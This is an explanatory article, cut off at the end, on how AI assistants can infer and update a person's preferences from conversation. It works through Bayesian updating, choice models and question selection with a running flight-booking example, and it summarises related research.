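# Learning a person's values from conversation and updating them as they change

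## What is a value function, and what does it mean to learn one from conversation?

A person's value function is a rule that scores outcomes by how good they are for that person. Given two flights or two diets, it gives the higher score to the one that suits the person better. Hardly anyone could write down their own rule, but economists and computer scientists use it as a model. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites theorems showing that a single scale of scores can represent any preferences that satisfy certain consistency axioms. Software that books travel or plans exercise for someone needs an estimate of that person's value function, and one way to get it is to talk with the person.

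Machine learning papers usually call this kind of rule a reward function. "Value function" also has an older meaning in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains systems by trial and reward. There it means a prediction of how much reward a system will collect from a given situation. A person's value function is a standard for judging outcomes, not a prediction.

Suppose Dana flies from Boston to Denver once a month and has an AI assistant book her flights. At first she is a graduate student who will sit through a layover to save $150. Two years later she has a salary and a small child, and she wants the shortest trip she can get. The instruction "Book me the cheapest flight on Friday" settles one booking. It doesn't help the assistant choose in a week when a nonstop costs five dollars more than the cheapest fare, but her value function would.

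A single choice also isn't enough to determine a person's value function, because different values can produce the same choice. *Acquiring Semantic Knowledge for User Model Updates via Human-Agent Alignment Dialogues* (Chen, Tielman and colleagues, 2023) describes an assistant that advises a man to cycle to work for his health. He does cycle, but for the environment. The advice suits him by accident, and a later suggestion to drive to a gym would not.

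*Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (2022) uses a flight-booking game, FlightPref, to study the difference between following an instruction and learning preferences. A user sees three flights and describes the best one in words, for example "the flight with the most stops". In each round that follows, three new flights appear, and the assistant either guesses which one the user prefers or asks for another description. Both players lose points if the guess is wrong. A right guess earns more points the longer the assistant has gone without help. An assistant that only follows the first description does badly, because the next three flights may differ in price but not in stops.

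### The learning loop

The assistant's stored estimate of Dana's value function is called its user model. To learn, the assistant asks Dana a question or notices a remark, updates the user model, uses it to choose a flight, and treats Dana's reaction as evidence for the next update. Asking questions is a form of elicitation, as is showing someone examples and seeing which they prefer.

*AI Alignment Dialogues* (Chen, Tielman and colleagues, 2022) describes this loop for software that helps people exercise or eat better. In its example, a user named John sets an exercise schedule and later tires of it. When he complains, the assistant asks whether he has lost the motivation to exercise. He is still motivated, but he wants more variety and would like to swim. Either the user or the assistant can start such a dialogue. It begins with changes to the plan, such as moving or cancelling a session,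 and may go on to the reasons behind the plan. The assistant then changes the user model or drops the subject.

Chen and colleagues trace bad advice to three sources: the assistant may reason badly from a correct user model, the model may have been wrong from the start, or something may have changed since. Different changes can lead to the same request. If Dana suddenly asks for a nonstop flight, there may be a storm over Chicago, she may be ill that week, or she may now dislike layovers in general. Only a general dislike of layovers is a change in her preferences, so only that should affect how the assistant books her flights next spring.

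### Weights, profiles and transcripts

A user model can be a short list of numbers, one weight for each feature of a flight, which a program can use to rank options with little computation. In *LISTEN to Your Preferences* (Jovine, Ye and colleagues, 2025), a language model (the kind of text-trained system behind ChatGPT) read a person's written wishes and proposed a weight for each numerical attribute. A program then scored every option, and the language model reviewed the top-scoring one and adjusted the weights. This let the language model search 4,938 university exam timetables without reading them all.

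Weighted sums handle firm requirements poorly, because a low enough price can make up for anything, including a missing feature that the buyer insisted on. Jovine and colleagues measured the problem by drawing 10,000 random sets of weights and counting how often the top-scoring item was among those the person had ranked. For headphones with a strict budget and required features, this happened with 5.5% of the sets. Without those requirements, it happened with 24.4%, and their weight-based method did markedly better. Another method, in which the language model compared small batches of options directly against the written wishes, did well on both versions. Each test relied on one person's ranking, so the results are better evidence of how weights fail than of how often they do.

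Commercial recommender systems mostly store less readable numbers. *Bridging Textual Profiles and Latent User Embeddings for Personalization* (Tan, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) explains that these systems compress a history of clicks and purchases into one long vector, called an embedding. Embeddings work well for ranking items, but Dana could not look through hers and find the entry about layovers.

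She could do that with a text profile, such as "Takes one stop to save money, but never lands after midnight." A sentence can hold a condition or an exception, and as *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations* (2026) points out, a user can delete a wrong inference from the profile or add a new interest. Producing a good profile is harder, because many different summaries of one person can be valid and there is no single correct one to train against. Tan and colleagues instead reward a profile-writing model when its profile helps to predict the user's next purchase. The resulting profiles beat strong baselines at recommendation and were more useful than the raw history for predicting purchases and ratings. But a profile trained this way describes what people buy, which may differ from what they would like to buy.

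The third possibility is to keep past conversations and consult them when needed. Transcripts preserve her wording, her reasons and the circumstances, but they are awkward to search and correct. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes how ChatGPT has moved in this direction. Its memory began in April 2024 as a list of saved notes, which the company found tended to go stale. In 2025 it added a background process that draws on past chats, and in 2026 it built a new memory system around that process. Users can read and correct a summary, so the system combines transcripts with a text profile. Removing a fact takes more work. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* tells users to delete both the saved memory and the chat in which they first mentioned the fact, and to check archived chats, files and connected apps.

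### The basic mathematics

The simplest value function is a weighted sum. Let φ(x) be the list of features of an option x, and θ the list of weights that a person puts on them. The score of x is

θ·φ(x) = θ₁φ₁(x) + θ₂φ₂(x) + … + θₙφₙ(x)

Suppose that, for Dana the student, a flight loses 1 point for every $100 of fare, 0.5 for each stop and 0.1 for each hour of travel. A nonstop flight at $400 that takes 4.5 hours scores −4 − 0 − 0.45 = −4.45. A one-stop flight at $250 that takes 7 hours scores −2.5 − 0.5 − 0.7 = −3.70. The one-stop flight is better for her by 0.75 points.

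People do not always pick the option with the higher score, so a learning system needs a rule that links scores to choices. The standard one for two options is the Bradley-Terry model:

P(a chosen over b) = σ(θ·φ(a) − θ·φ(b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The function σ turns any difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. A difference of zero gives 0.5, and Dana's difference of 0.75 gives 0.68. The model therefore predicts that she will take the one-stop flight about two times in three.

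Bradley-Terry is the two-option case of Boltzmann rationality, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe as the most common choice model in AI alignment. In this model, the probability of each choice is proportional to exp(β × expected utility). When β is 0 the person chooses at random, and when β is large the person almost always picks the best option. The Bradley-Terry formula above sets β to 1. Doubling every weight changes the probabilities in the same way as doubling β, so we can't tell from choices alone whether a person has strong preferences or chooses carefully.

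To learn θ, a system starts with probabilities over the possible weights and revises them by Bayes' rule:

P(θ | evidence) ∝ P(evidence | θ) × P(θ)

In words, the new probability of a set of weights is proportional to its old probability times the probability that those weights gave to what the person then said or did. The revised probabilities are called the posterior. Suppose the assistant considers only two possibilities, that Dana still has the student's weights or that she has a parent's: 0.5 points lost per $100, 1.5 per stop and 0.1 per hour. She is 73% likely to choose the nonstop under the parent's weights and 32% likely under the student's. If the assistant begins 80% sure of the student's weights and Dana picks the nonstop, the probability of the parent's weights rises from 20% to 0.2 × 0.73 / (0.2 × 0.73 + 0.8 × 0.32), or about 36%. If she picks the nonstop again, it rises to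 56%. The same formula applies to a remark such as "I can't face another layover", provided that the system can estimate how probable the remark is under each set of weights.

### Why talk, when there is behaviour to observe?

The formula accepts choices as well as words, so an assistant could learn from Dana's bookings alone. In *AI Alignment Dialogues*, Chen and colleagues mainly argue that behavioural data record what people did and do now, but leave out what they want to do and have not yet done. If someone is trying to start exercising, the data mostly show them not exercising, so a system that treats those data as the person's preference will help them stay inactive. In dialogue, the person can state the goal directly, and the assistant can explain its advice in the same terms.

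The argument is strongest where people want to behave differently than they do. It is weaker for flights, where Dana's bookings mostly match her wishes, but it still applies because her two years of one-stop bookings reflect what she could afford as a student. In their 2023 paper, Chen and colleagues present dialogue as a complement to behavioural data, not a replacement.

Another weakness of behaviour as evidence is that it does not separate what people want from the mistakes they make pursuing it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showing that even a preference for simpler explanations does not rule out absurd ones, such as that a person systematically chooses what they like least. Asking the person "did you mean to do that?" can help, but the system then has to assume something about how people's words relate to their values.

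People also describe themselves imperfectly. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* compared the weights that best explained participants' choices with the weights participants said they had used. The average correlation ranged from 0.57 to 0.86 across studies, well above what a sample of decision scientists had predicted. Between a third and a half of participants correctly reported their whole method of choosing, two to three times as many as expected by chance. These results are encouraging for elicitation, but the lowest correlation, 0.57, accounts for only about a third of the variation in the weights. The experiments also tested only whether people can report on choices they have just made in a controlled setting, so they don't show whether Dana can say what she will want after her child is born.

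Even an honest description leaves gaps. When Jovine and colleagues gave other people a decision-maker's written wishes and asked them to pick the best item, many picked something outside that person's own ranking, though each comparison included only four such attempts. People also may not enjoy the questions. Chen and colleagues ran two focus groups in which 13 adults read sample dialogues, and some found it confusing or annoying when the assistant moved from the exercise plan to their underlying values. This was a small group reacting to scripts, but their response is a reason for Dana's assistant to ask about layovers before asking what matters in life.

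### From restaurant advice to language models

Conversational systems with user models are older than language models. *A Personalized System for Conversational Recommendations* (Thompson, Göker and Langley, 2004) traces the idea to a book recommender that Elaine Rich described in 1979. It asked a few typed questions, assigned the user to a stereotype, and adjusted from there, based mostly on yes-or-no answers. Dialogue systems for air travel followed in the 1990s. They typically asked questions in a fixed order and required every constraint before offering a flight.

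Thompson and colleagues built the Adaptive Place Advisor, a spoken system that recommended restaurants around San Francisco and remembered its users between conversations. It gave each attribute a weight (0.4 for cuisine and 0.1 for parking, in one example) and each value a probability, such as 0.35 for Italian food. To score a restaurant, it multiplied each attribute's weight by the probability of the restaurant's value for that attribute, added the results, and multiplied the sum by the fraction of times the user had accepted that restaurant when offered it. Accepting a restaurant raised the weights and probabilities behind that choice, but rejecting one counted only against the restaurant itself, because the user had asked for some of its characteristics.

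The designers preferred to learn from ordinary conversation because questionnaires irritate people and users often cannot state their preferences clearly until they know the field. In a trial with 24 people over about 15 sessions each, the number of exchanges needed to find a restaurant fell from 8.7 to 5.5 for participants whose user model was learning, and rose from 7.6 to 10.3 for the others. The trial found no significant difference in satisfaction or in how often the first suggestion was acceptable, so it shows that a user model shortens the conversation but not that it improves the choice.

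Language models removed the need for scripted questions and small grammars, so Jovine and colleagues could start from a paragraph of ordinary English. *AI and My Values* (2026) examines how people judge a language model's attempts to extract their values from casual chat.

Most of these methods assume that a person's values stay fixed. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, observe that existing alignment techniques model a person with a single, static reward function. FlightPref, for instance, keeps the user's reward function the same in every round. The Adaptive Place Advisor adjusts its weights, but each step is proportional to the current weight, so a new taste that starts from a low probability rises slowly. OpenAI's newer memory revises itself as time passes, and its leading example is a trip to Singapore that moves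 from the future into the past. The date is enough to make that update, but it can't be used to tell when a traveller stops minding the price.

The two sets of weights from earlier show how assuming that values are permanent can make an assistant slow to recognise a change. Suppose the assistant starts with even odds between them, assumes the true set never changes, and sees Dana offered the same two flights every month. After she books the one-stop flight ten times in a row, the odds in favour of the student's weights exceed 10,000 to 1. If she then changes and books only nonstops, each booking divides those odds by about 2.3, so the assistant needs twelve of them, a year of bookings, before it considers the parent's weights more likely.

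## How can a system infer what someone values from what they say?

When Dana says "I'd like the JetBlue flight", she tells the assistant which flight to book. She could have called it "the expensive one" or "the 2 p.m. flight", so her naming the airline is also evidence of what matters to her. Such inferences belong to pragmatics, the study of how people mean more than their words literally state. *PragReST* (2026) describes the central step, in which a listener compares what the speaker said with what they would probably have said if they had meant something else.

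To use Bayes' rule, the system must estimate how likely Dana's remark would be under each set of weights. This is hard because Dana could phrase the same wish in thousands of ways.

### Picking out a flight and describing a taste

*Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* estimates it with a model of the speaker. The model assumes that people describe a flight with two aims. They want the listener to book the right flight now, and they want to convey preferences that will help with later bookings. Each aim gets its own term:

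P(u | θ, M) = α·p_action(u | θ, M) + (1 − α)·p_reward(u | θ)

Here u is the remark, M is the set of flights on offer and θ is the list of the speaker's weights. The number α, between 0 and 1, measures how nearsighted the speaker is. A speaker with α = 1 cares only about the current booking, and one with α = 0 cares only about describing their tastes.

The action term takes two steps. The model first works out which flight a person with weights θ would want. It then asks how likely the person is to use the words u for that flight, which depends on how reliably a listener would find the flight from those words. Adding up over every flight ξ on offer gives

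p_action(u | θ, M) = Σ p_refer(u | ξ, M) × p_opt(ξ | θ, M)

The reward term is the probability that someone with these weights would use these words to describe what they like in general, whichever flights are on offer.

Suppose that the only JetBlue flight is also the most expensive, and that the assistant starts with two equally likely explanations: Dana likes JetBlue, or she likes expensive flights. Either taste would lead her to this flight, so her choice alone leaves the odds even. Now consider her words. If she only wanted to pick out the flight, "the JetBlue flight" and "the expensive flight" would work equally well, so the action term is 0.5 under both explanations. As a description of taste, however, "JetBlue" is much more natural from someone who likes JetBlue. Let the reward term be 0.9 for that explanation and 0.1 for the other. With α = 0.5, the probabilities of the remark are

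Likes JetBlue: 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.70

Likes expensive flights: 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.30

The explanations started out equally likely, so their new probabilities are also 0.70 and 0.30. If Dana makes the same remark about a similar set of flights, the probabilities become proportional to 0.7 × 0.7 and 0.3 × 0.3, which gives about 0.84 and 0.16.

The result depends heavily on α. At α = 1, the two remarks would leave the odds even, and at α = 0, they would make the assistant almost 99% sure that Dana likes JetBlue. The result also depends on the other flights. If JetBlue is the cheapest option the second time, a person who likes expensive flights would not want it, so the action term for that explanation falls to zero. With the other numbers unchanged, the probability that Dana likes JetBlue rises to 0.97. She may well also prefer cheap flights but care more about the airline, so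 the assistant should stay uncertain about how she feels about fares.

### What FlightPref showed

To test the model, the researchers paired online workers to play FlightPref and gave the "user" in each pair a made-up set of weights on eight flight features. They collected 2,568 remarks from 813 games. Some players described a single option ("i like the flight that is $64"), and others tried to list everything they liked. Many remarks did a bit of both, such as "one stop that is short".

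The researchers then tested the model on the 91 games with the highest scores. After each remark, they drew 1,000 random sets of three flights and counted how often the estimated weights picked the same flight as the true ones. Guessing would give 33%. The model reached 52.8% when it learned only from the flight the user meant, 57.8% when it learned only from the description, and 59.1% when it learned from both. For comparison, knowing three of the eight weights exactly and nothing about the other five would give 60.2%.

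The combined model did only slightly better than the model that used descriptions alone, but descriptions and flight choices were useful at different times. Descriptions helped most at the start of a game, because people tend to mention their strongest preferences. Later descriptions often repeated these, while each new choice of flight gave some evidence about every feature.

The model applied α = 0.5 to every remark, which is too rigid. Someone who asks for "the cheap jetblue flight" may like JetBlue in general, or may just be naming the one flight that fits. When the researchers let an idealised version use whichever reading worked better in each round, accuracy rose to 62.9%. The language model, BERT, is several generations old, and a current one would probably follow the remarks better. The game's design would still limit how far the results apply, because players could see their weights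 on the screen, whereas Dana has no such list, and the test games came from the pairs who had communicated best.

### Praise, complaints and corrections

People also react after the assistant has acted. Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, split each reaction into a sentiment, which is a number for how positive or negative it is, and the features that the sentiment is about. Their method then looks for weights that explain the sentiment:

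ζ = f·θ + noise

Here ζ is the sentiment, f is the list of features the remark is about, and θ is the list of weights, as before.

The features in f depend on the type of remark. "Great booking" is about what the assistant just did, so f contains all the features of the flight it booked. "You should have taken the 2 p.m." is about an alternative, so f contains that flight's features. "I hate layovers" is about layovers, so f contains only layovers. Praise for a booking is less informative than a description like "I hate layovers" because it applies to the airline, the fare and the departure time together, and the system needs further remarks to tell which of them Dana liked.

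Sumers and colleagues used a two-player game to study how people give such feedback. The learner steered a robot around a screen to collect coloured shapes. The teacher could see how many points each shape was worth and sent messages after every round. Each of the 104 pairs played ten rounds. General praise or criticism appeared in 63% of the rounds, descriptions ("I think Yellow is bad") in 34%, and references to something the learner should have done instead in only 6%. Teachers mostly began with descriptions and moved to praise as the learner improved.

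The researchers then recruited another 148 people to teach one of three programs. A "literal" learner, which used only the sentiment people expressed, earned 34.7% of the highest possible score on average. A small neural network trained on the earlier messages to predict the weights directly earned 35.0%. A "pragmatic" learner earned 42.8%, close to the 44.3% of human learners, who had the advantage of seeing their score. The pragmatic learner worked like the literal one but also assumed that people probably like a thing they mention without judging it, as in "pink circles", and that a feature they never mention probably isn't worth pursuing.

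The second assumption suits a game in which the teacher knows the value of everything on the screen, but it is riskier for an assistant that books flights. Dana may never mention legroom because every seat so far has had enough, and an assistant that read her silence as indifference could book her a cramped one. The neural network, meanwhile, misread negative descriptions, which were rare in its training data.

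Like FlightPref, the method assumes that preferences stay fixed. With the literal learner's settings, "I love JetBlue", scored at +15, would move the weight on JetBlue from 0 to 14.7. An equally strong "I can't stand JetBlue" would then bring it back to about zero, which means indifference. If Dana has changed her mind about the airline, that estimate matches neither her old view nor her new one.

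### Using a language model to judge the remark

These systems dealt with a few features and a narrow vocabulary. A newer approach uses a language model to estimate how probable a remark is. *Where and What* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a shopping assistant that can see the items in a store. In the paper's example, a shopper agrees that a pair of blue jeans is the right size but asks for other options, and later accepts grey trousers. For each item in view, the assistant compares how likely the shopper would be to make the remark if they wanted the item with how likely they would be to make it if they didn't. A shopper who wanted the jeans would have less reason to ask for other options, so the request counts against the jeans even though the shopper didn't criticize them.

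With the comparison, the assistant's first suggestion was right 38.8% and 39.4% of the time on two collections of shopping dialogues, up from 31.9% and 34.0% without it. Before making the comparison, however, the system reduces each remark to a short record of the shopper's intention and any attribute they named. This makes the calculation manageable but discards most of the evidence in the choice of words, which is what distinguished "the JetBlue flight" from "the expensive flight".

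### Do language models update like this on their own?

In most assistants, a language model reads the conversation and answers, with no separate program to do the Bayesian arithmetic. Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested how close this comes to proper updating. They used a simplified version of the flight game with five rounds, in each of which the model recommended one of three flights and then learned which one the user had chosen. The 624 simulated users had fixed preferences about departure time, duration, stops and price. They said nothing beyond naming their choice, so the experiment tested updating separately from interpreting language.

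The researchers compared the models with the Bayesian Assistant, a program that kept a probability for every possible set of preferences and updated them with Bayes' rule after each choice. On new sets of flights, this program matched the user's choice 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five. The eight off-the-shelf models ended between 37% and 58%, and most of them hardly improved after the first round. Giving the models thirty rounds of evidence or telling them to reason step by step made little difference. People who played the assistant ended at 47%, so the task is hard for people too.

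Qiu and colleagues then gave three of the smaller models extra training. In "oracle teaching", the models learned to predict the flight that the user actually chose. In "Bayesian teaching", they learned to imitate the Bayesian Assistant, including its wrong guesses. Models ended at 68% to 76% after Bayesian teaching, compared with 53% to 62% after oracle teaching. After one round, the user's choice often depends on preferences that the model has had no chance to learn. The Bayesian Assistant's guess depends only on the evidence so far, which makes it a better example of how to use that evidence.

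The skill carried over to other tasks. Without training on hotels, the imitators recommended the right one 59% to 66% of the time, while the original models did so 36% to 41% of the time. The imitators also improved at recommending real products from written descriptions, where it would be difficult to list every possible preference and apply Bayes' rule exactly.

Results with real people were more mixed. The researchers asked 500 participants to state their preferences and then choose among flights. Every system was less accurate than it had been with simulated users, because people's choices did not always match what they had said they wanted. The off-the-shelf models did well from the first round but still didn't improve. Qiu and colleagues attribute this to the models' general knowledge, such as that most people like cheap flights, which often lets a model guess right without learning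 anything about the individual. An assistant could therefore seem to have learned Dana's preferences when it was only guessing from what travellers usually want, and its guesses would start to fail if her tastes were unusual. The models that had learned to imitate the Bayesian Assistant did better with real people than the Bayesian Assistant itself, whose strict calculations made little allowance for inconsistent choices.

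The models in these tests included Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 Mini, so the scores are weak evidence about the best models available at the end of 2026. However, *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (November 2026) still describes language models as unreliable both at updating beliefs about a hidden fact and at choosing informative questions. The best frontier model it reports scored 40% on its main test, but that test is a puzzle about hidden circuits, so the result is only indirect evidence about how well models infer people's preferences.

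### Right recommendations and right beliefs

A flight recommendation can be right for the wrong reason, just as the advice to cycle to work can. If the assistant mistakenly believes that Dana likes expensive flights, the error will become apparent only when JetBlue cuts its fares.

Qiu and colleagues checked the model's beliefs about the user separately from its recommendations. They had the simulated user ask questions such as "on a scale of 1 to 5, what is my preference for price?" and then calculated which flight best fit the model's answers. These flights were generally better recommendations than the ones the model gave directly, so the models had learned more about the user than they used when recommending. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap with film ratings. Models read a series of ratings by a user who belonged to one of four types. Larger models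 were better at identifying the type, but this did not reliably make them better at predicting how the user would rate another film.

In *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) looked inside Qiu and colleagues' trained models to see where such gaps arise. In the version of Google's Gemma 2 they focused on, the model trained by Bayesian teaching matched the Bayesian Assistant's recommendation 84% of the time, and the oracle-trained model matched it 69% of the time. Using probes, which are simple statistical tools trained to read information from a model's internal activity, they could recover estimates of the user's preferences from both models. The estimates from the Bayes-trained model were closer to the Bayesian Assistant's.

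A model can contain information that doesn't affect its answers. To test for this, the researchers next altered the model's internal activity to resemble what it would be for a user with a strong preference, such as for late departures. They then checked whether the recommendation changed when it should and otherwise stayed the same. The Bayes-trained model got this right 77% of the time. The oracle-trained model got it right 52% of the time, close to chance, so it seemed to make little use of the preferences it had stored.

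A final comparison supports this. The researchers used the beliefs they had read from each model to calculate which flight had the highest expected score. For the Bayes-trained model, agreement with the Bayesian Assistant rose only from 84% to 86%, while for the oracle-trained model it rose from 69% to 78%. The oracle-trained model therefore had less accurate beliefs and also did not make full use of them. Counting correct recommendations alone would not have separated these two problems.

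The Bayes-trained model gave an average probability of 0.74 to the flight it chose, compared with 0.46 for its teacher, the Bayesian Assistant, at the standard setting. This difference matters if a system uses such probabilities to decide whether to check with the user. All these findings come from small models and a simple task with four features, and the probes may have missed information that the models stored in more complex forms.

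### Carrying preferences to new tasks

Dana would like the assistant to apply what it learned from booking flights when it books a train. In *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making*, Hyk and Saisubramanian (2026) tried to make preferences reusable by writing them as rules. Their system, CLIPR, looks through examples of the decisions it will face, asks about preferences that would affect them, and turns the answers into a short numbered list of rules. A language model uses the list whenever a request has several reasonable answers. Rules written by one model often worked when another model used them, although how well varied by task and pair of models.

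In a study with 30 young adults, the system asked up to five questions about kitchen preferences and then made decisions in 55 situations. Some situations were like the examples, and others involved new objects, social settings or tasks outside the kitchen.

| Method | Familiar situations | New situations |
|---|---|---|
| CLIPR, which writes rules | 84.0% | 87.3% |
| GATE, which keeps the transcript | 69.5% | 85.3% |
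| CIPHER, which learns from corrections | 61.4% | 80.5% |

The rules carried over well to new situations, but all three methods scored higher there than in the familiar ones, which suggests that the new situations were easier. In the new situations, CLIPR's lead over CIPHER was statistically significant, but its two-point lead over the transcript was not. The benefit of writing rules is clearer in the familiar situations. Participants also found the system less tiring to use.

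Turning an answer into a rule can change its meaning. In an excerpt from the study, the system asked how a participant liked drinks with a meal. The participant answered "Cold, always", and the system wrote "Always serve drinks cold", a rule that would also apply to morning coffee. The same participant wanted to avoid caffeine after 2 p.m., but the system changed this to "after lunch". Almost 97% of participants agreed that the rules represented their preferences, so people may not notice such changes when they read a list. Hyk and Saisubramanian assume that preferences stay stable while the system is in use.

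### What the wording leaves open

When people describe their preferences, they most often leave out how they trade one off against another. Suppose Dana asks for "something cheap with few stops". She wanted that as a student and still wants it as a parent. But under the weights given earlier, she would have paid up to $50 to avoid a stop as a student and would pay up to $300 now. Her request fits both sets of weights equally well, so repeating it would not help the assistant tell them apart. Even the FlightPref players who tried to describe all their preferences left these trade-offs unclear. A choice between two real flights can reveal them, and so can a well-chosen question.

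Some polite remarks are very weak evidence of what a person values. Suppose Dana says "that's fine, thanks" 90% of the time when she likes a booking and 70% of the time when she is mildly disappointed. Hearing the remark then raises the odds that she is satisfied by a factor of only about 1.3. An assistant that treated every friendly reply as strong approval would soon become confident in a mistaken model of her preferences, because she was too polite to correct it.

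Sarcasm is worse because it can reverse the evidence. A program that scores sentiment word by word could take "great, another layover" as praise and raise Dana's weight on layovers. Exaggeration distorts amounts. If she says she would pay a million dollars to avoid Chicago, she dislikes the airport, but the figure doesn't show how much she would actually pay. *Non-literal Understanding of Number Words by Language Models* (2025) found that language models' interpretations of exaggerated and round prices correlated poorly with people's. The models' difference from people was not due to a lack of knowledge about typical prices or how people feel about them.

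The same words can also mean different things when different people say them. Samanta and colleagues simulated patients who described their symptoms accurately, exaggerated them or played them down. Larger models were better at recognising a patient's style but still had trouble using it to judge how urgent the case was. A travel assistant faces the same problem if Dana calls every delay a disaster, so it has to learn how she talks as well as what she wants.

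In *When Contextual Inference Fails*, Bila, Naszádi and colleagues (2026) studied how language models handle differences in what speakers leave unsaid. The models followed instructions to build with coloured blocks, and some instructions omitted a colour or a number. One speaker left out only what the model could infer from the previous step. With the other speaker, that inference was often wrong. GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 all reported less confidence when the unreliable speaker left something out. But when the models could ask clarifying questions for a small penalty, they did not use what they had learned about the speakers efficiently, as in the flight experiments. Some asked too many whoever was speaking, and others kept guessing.

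Finally, people can be wrong about their options. Dana might ask for the JetBlue flight because she thinks it is the only nonstop, when Delta has one too. FlightPref's speaker model assumes that she knows which flights are available, so it would infer that she prefers JetBlue. To avoid this mistake, the assistant would have to estimate her beliefs about the flights as well as her weights, and a single request can't determine both. If she adds "since it's the only nonstop", the assistant learns that she wants a nonstop and can tell her about the Delta flight.

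## Which questions should the system ask?

When Dana asks for "something cheap with few stops", the assistant still has to find out how much she would pay to avoid a stop. It can ask in several ways, which differ in what they reveal and how much effort she needs to answer.

An open question, such as "What matters to you when you fly?", gives her the most freedom. She might mention that she needs help with a stroller, which the assistant would not have thought to ask about. But she has to come up with the answer herself, and she may leave out the trade-offs, as the FlightPref players did. A yes-or-no question like "Do you mind layovers?" takes her a second to answer, but it only covers something the assistant has already thought of, and a "yes" doesn't show how much she minds.

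Pairwise comparisons are better for measuring trade-offs. If Dana prefers a $400 nonstop to a $250 flight that has one stop and takes two and a half hours longer, avoiding the stop and saving the time are together probably worth at least $150 to her. But she has to weigh several features at once, and it takes several comparisons to narrow the amount down.

The assistant can also invent an edge case to test the limits of what she has said. If her profile contains the rule "never lands after midnight", the assistant might ask whether she would take the only nonstop if it landed at 12:20 a.m. Her answer shows how firm the rule is, but the question wastes her time if no such flight ever comes up.

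People seem to like being asked for their preferences. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 530 people about ways of personalising a chatbot. Respondents viewed methods that ask for preferences or judgements more favourably than methods that infer them from demographics, chat history or psychological profiles. Their patience may still be limited, and the system must decide separately whether a question is worth asking.

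### GATE

Elicitation by language models largely began with generative active task elicitation (GATE), introduced in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023). Earlier methods either asked people to label examples from a fixed collection or left them to write their own instructions. In GATE, a language model interviews the person, and a language model then uses the transcript to predict the person's decisions.

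Li and colleagues tested GATE in three domains: which online articles a person would like to read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and which strings of text look like valid email addresses. Each of the 388 participants spent up to five minutes with one method. Some answered open questions written by GPT-4, some answered its yes-or-no questions, and some judged edge cases it invented. Others wrote a paragraph about their preferences, and in the article domain two more groups labelled existing articles. All participants then judged a set of new cases, and GPT-4 predicted their answers.

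The researchers scored GPT-4 by the probability it gave to the person's actual answer. If it predicted "yes" with probability 0.8 and the person said no, it scored 0.2. They calculated how far this score had risen after each minute of conversation, compared with GPT-4's guesses before the conversation began. They then took the area under this curve, which gives higher scores to methods that learn quickly.

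GATE's questions beat written prompts in 7 of 10 settings by this measure, and in 6 of 10 by total improvement, which ignores speed. Yes-or-no questions did better in every domain, but the difference was not statistically significant in moral reasoning. For articles, GATE also did significantly better than labelling, especially with open questions. Each method had only about 20 to 30 participants per domain, so the experiment is better evidence that interviewing works than of which type of question works best.

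The written prompts did worst with email addresses, where they made GPT-4's predictions slightly less accurate than no information did. One participant wrote that an address should end in .com or .co.uk and later accepted one ending in .edu. People also overestimated how much their paragraphs covered. In the task about articles, they rated the coverage 5.3 out of 7 just after writing, but 3.9 after seeing the test cases. Answering questions was no more demanding than writing a paragraph, and yes-or-no questions and edge cases were generally less demanding.

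### Expected information gain

GATE's prompt told GPT-4 to ask the most informative question it could, but nothing checked how informative the question was. Information theory offers a way to calculate this. It measures uncertainty by entropy:

H(θ) = −Σ P(θ) log₂ P(θ)

Here θ is a possible value function, P(θ) is its probability, and the sum runs over all the possibilities. Entropy is 0 bits when the system is certain, 1 bit when two possibilities are equally likely, and 2 bits when four are.

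The expected information gain of a question q is the entropy before the answer minus the average entropy after it:

EIG(q) = H(θ) − Σ P(y | q) × H(θ | y, q)

The sum runs over the possible answers y and weights each one by how likely it is.

Suppose Dana is either price-minded or time-minded, and either minds early flights or doesn't. The assistant considers the four possible value functions equally likely, so it starts with 2 bits of uncertainty. It could ask, "Would you pay $100 more to arrive two hours sooner?" Dana would say yes if she is time-minded and no if she is price-minded. Either answer leaves two possible value functions, or 1 bit of uncertainty, so the assistant gains 1 bit of information.

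Alternatively, it could ask, "Would you take a cheap one-stop flight at 6 a.m.?" Dana would say yes only if she is price-minded and doesn't mind early flights. A yes would identify her value function at once, but its probability is only one in four. A no has a probability of three in four and leaves three possibilities, or log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits of uncertainty. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.25 × 0 + 0.75 × 1.58 = 1.19 bits, so the question gains 0.81 bits. The first question is therefore better on average.

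This calculation assumes that each value function determines the answer. If Dana gives the "wrong" answer to the first question 10% of the time, perhaps because she misjudges what two hours are worth to her, its gain falls from 1 bit to 0.53. A reliable answer to the second question would then be more useful. An equivalent formula makes the effect of unreliable answers easier to see:

EIG(q) = H(y | q) − Σ P(θ) × H(y | θ, q)

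The first term measures how unpredictable the answer is now. The second measures how unpredictable it would remain if the system already knew the person's value function. A good question has a high first term and a low second one. *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a system that asks about someone's favourite ice cream to recommend films. The answer is hard to predict, but knowing the person's taste in films would not make it any easier, so the gain is zero.

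Information gain also treats all uncertainty about a person's values alike, whereas value of information counts only what would improve the next decision.

### OPEN

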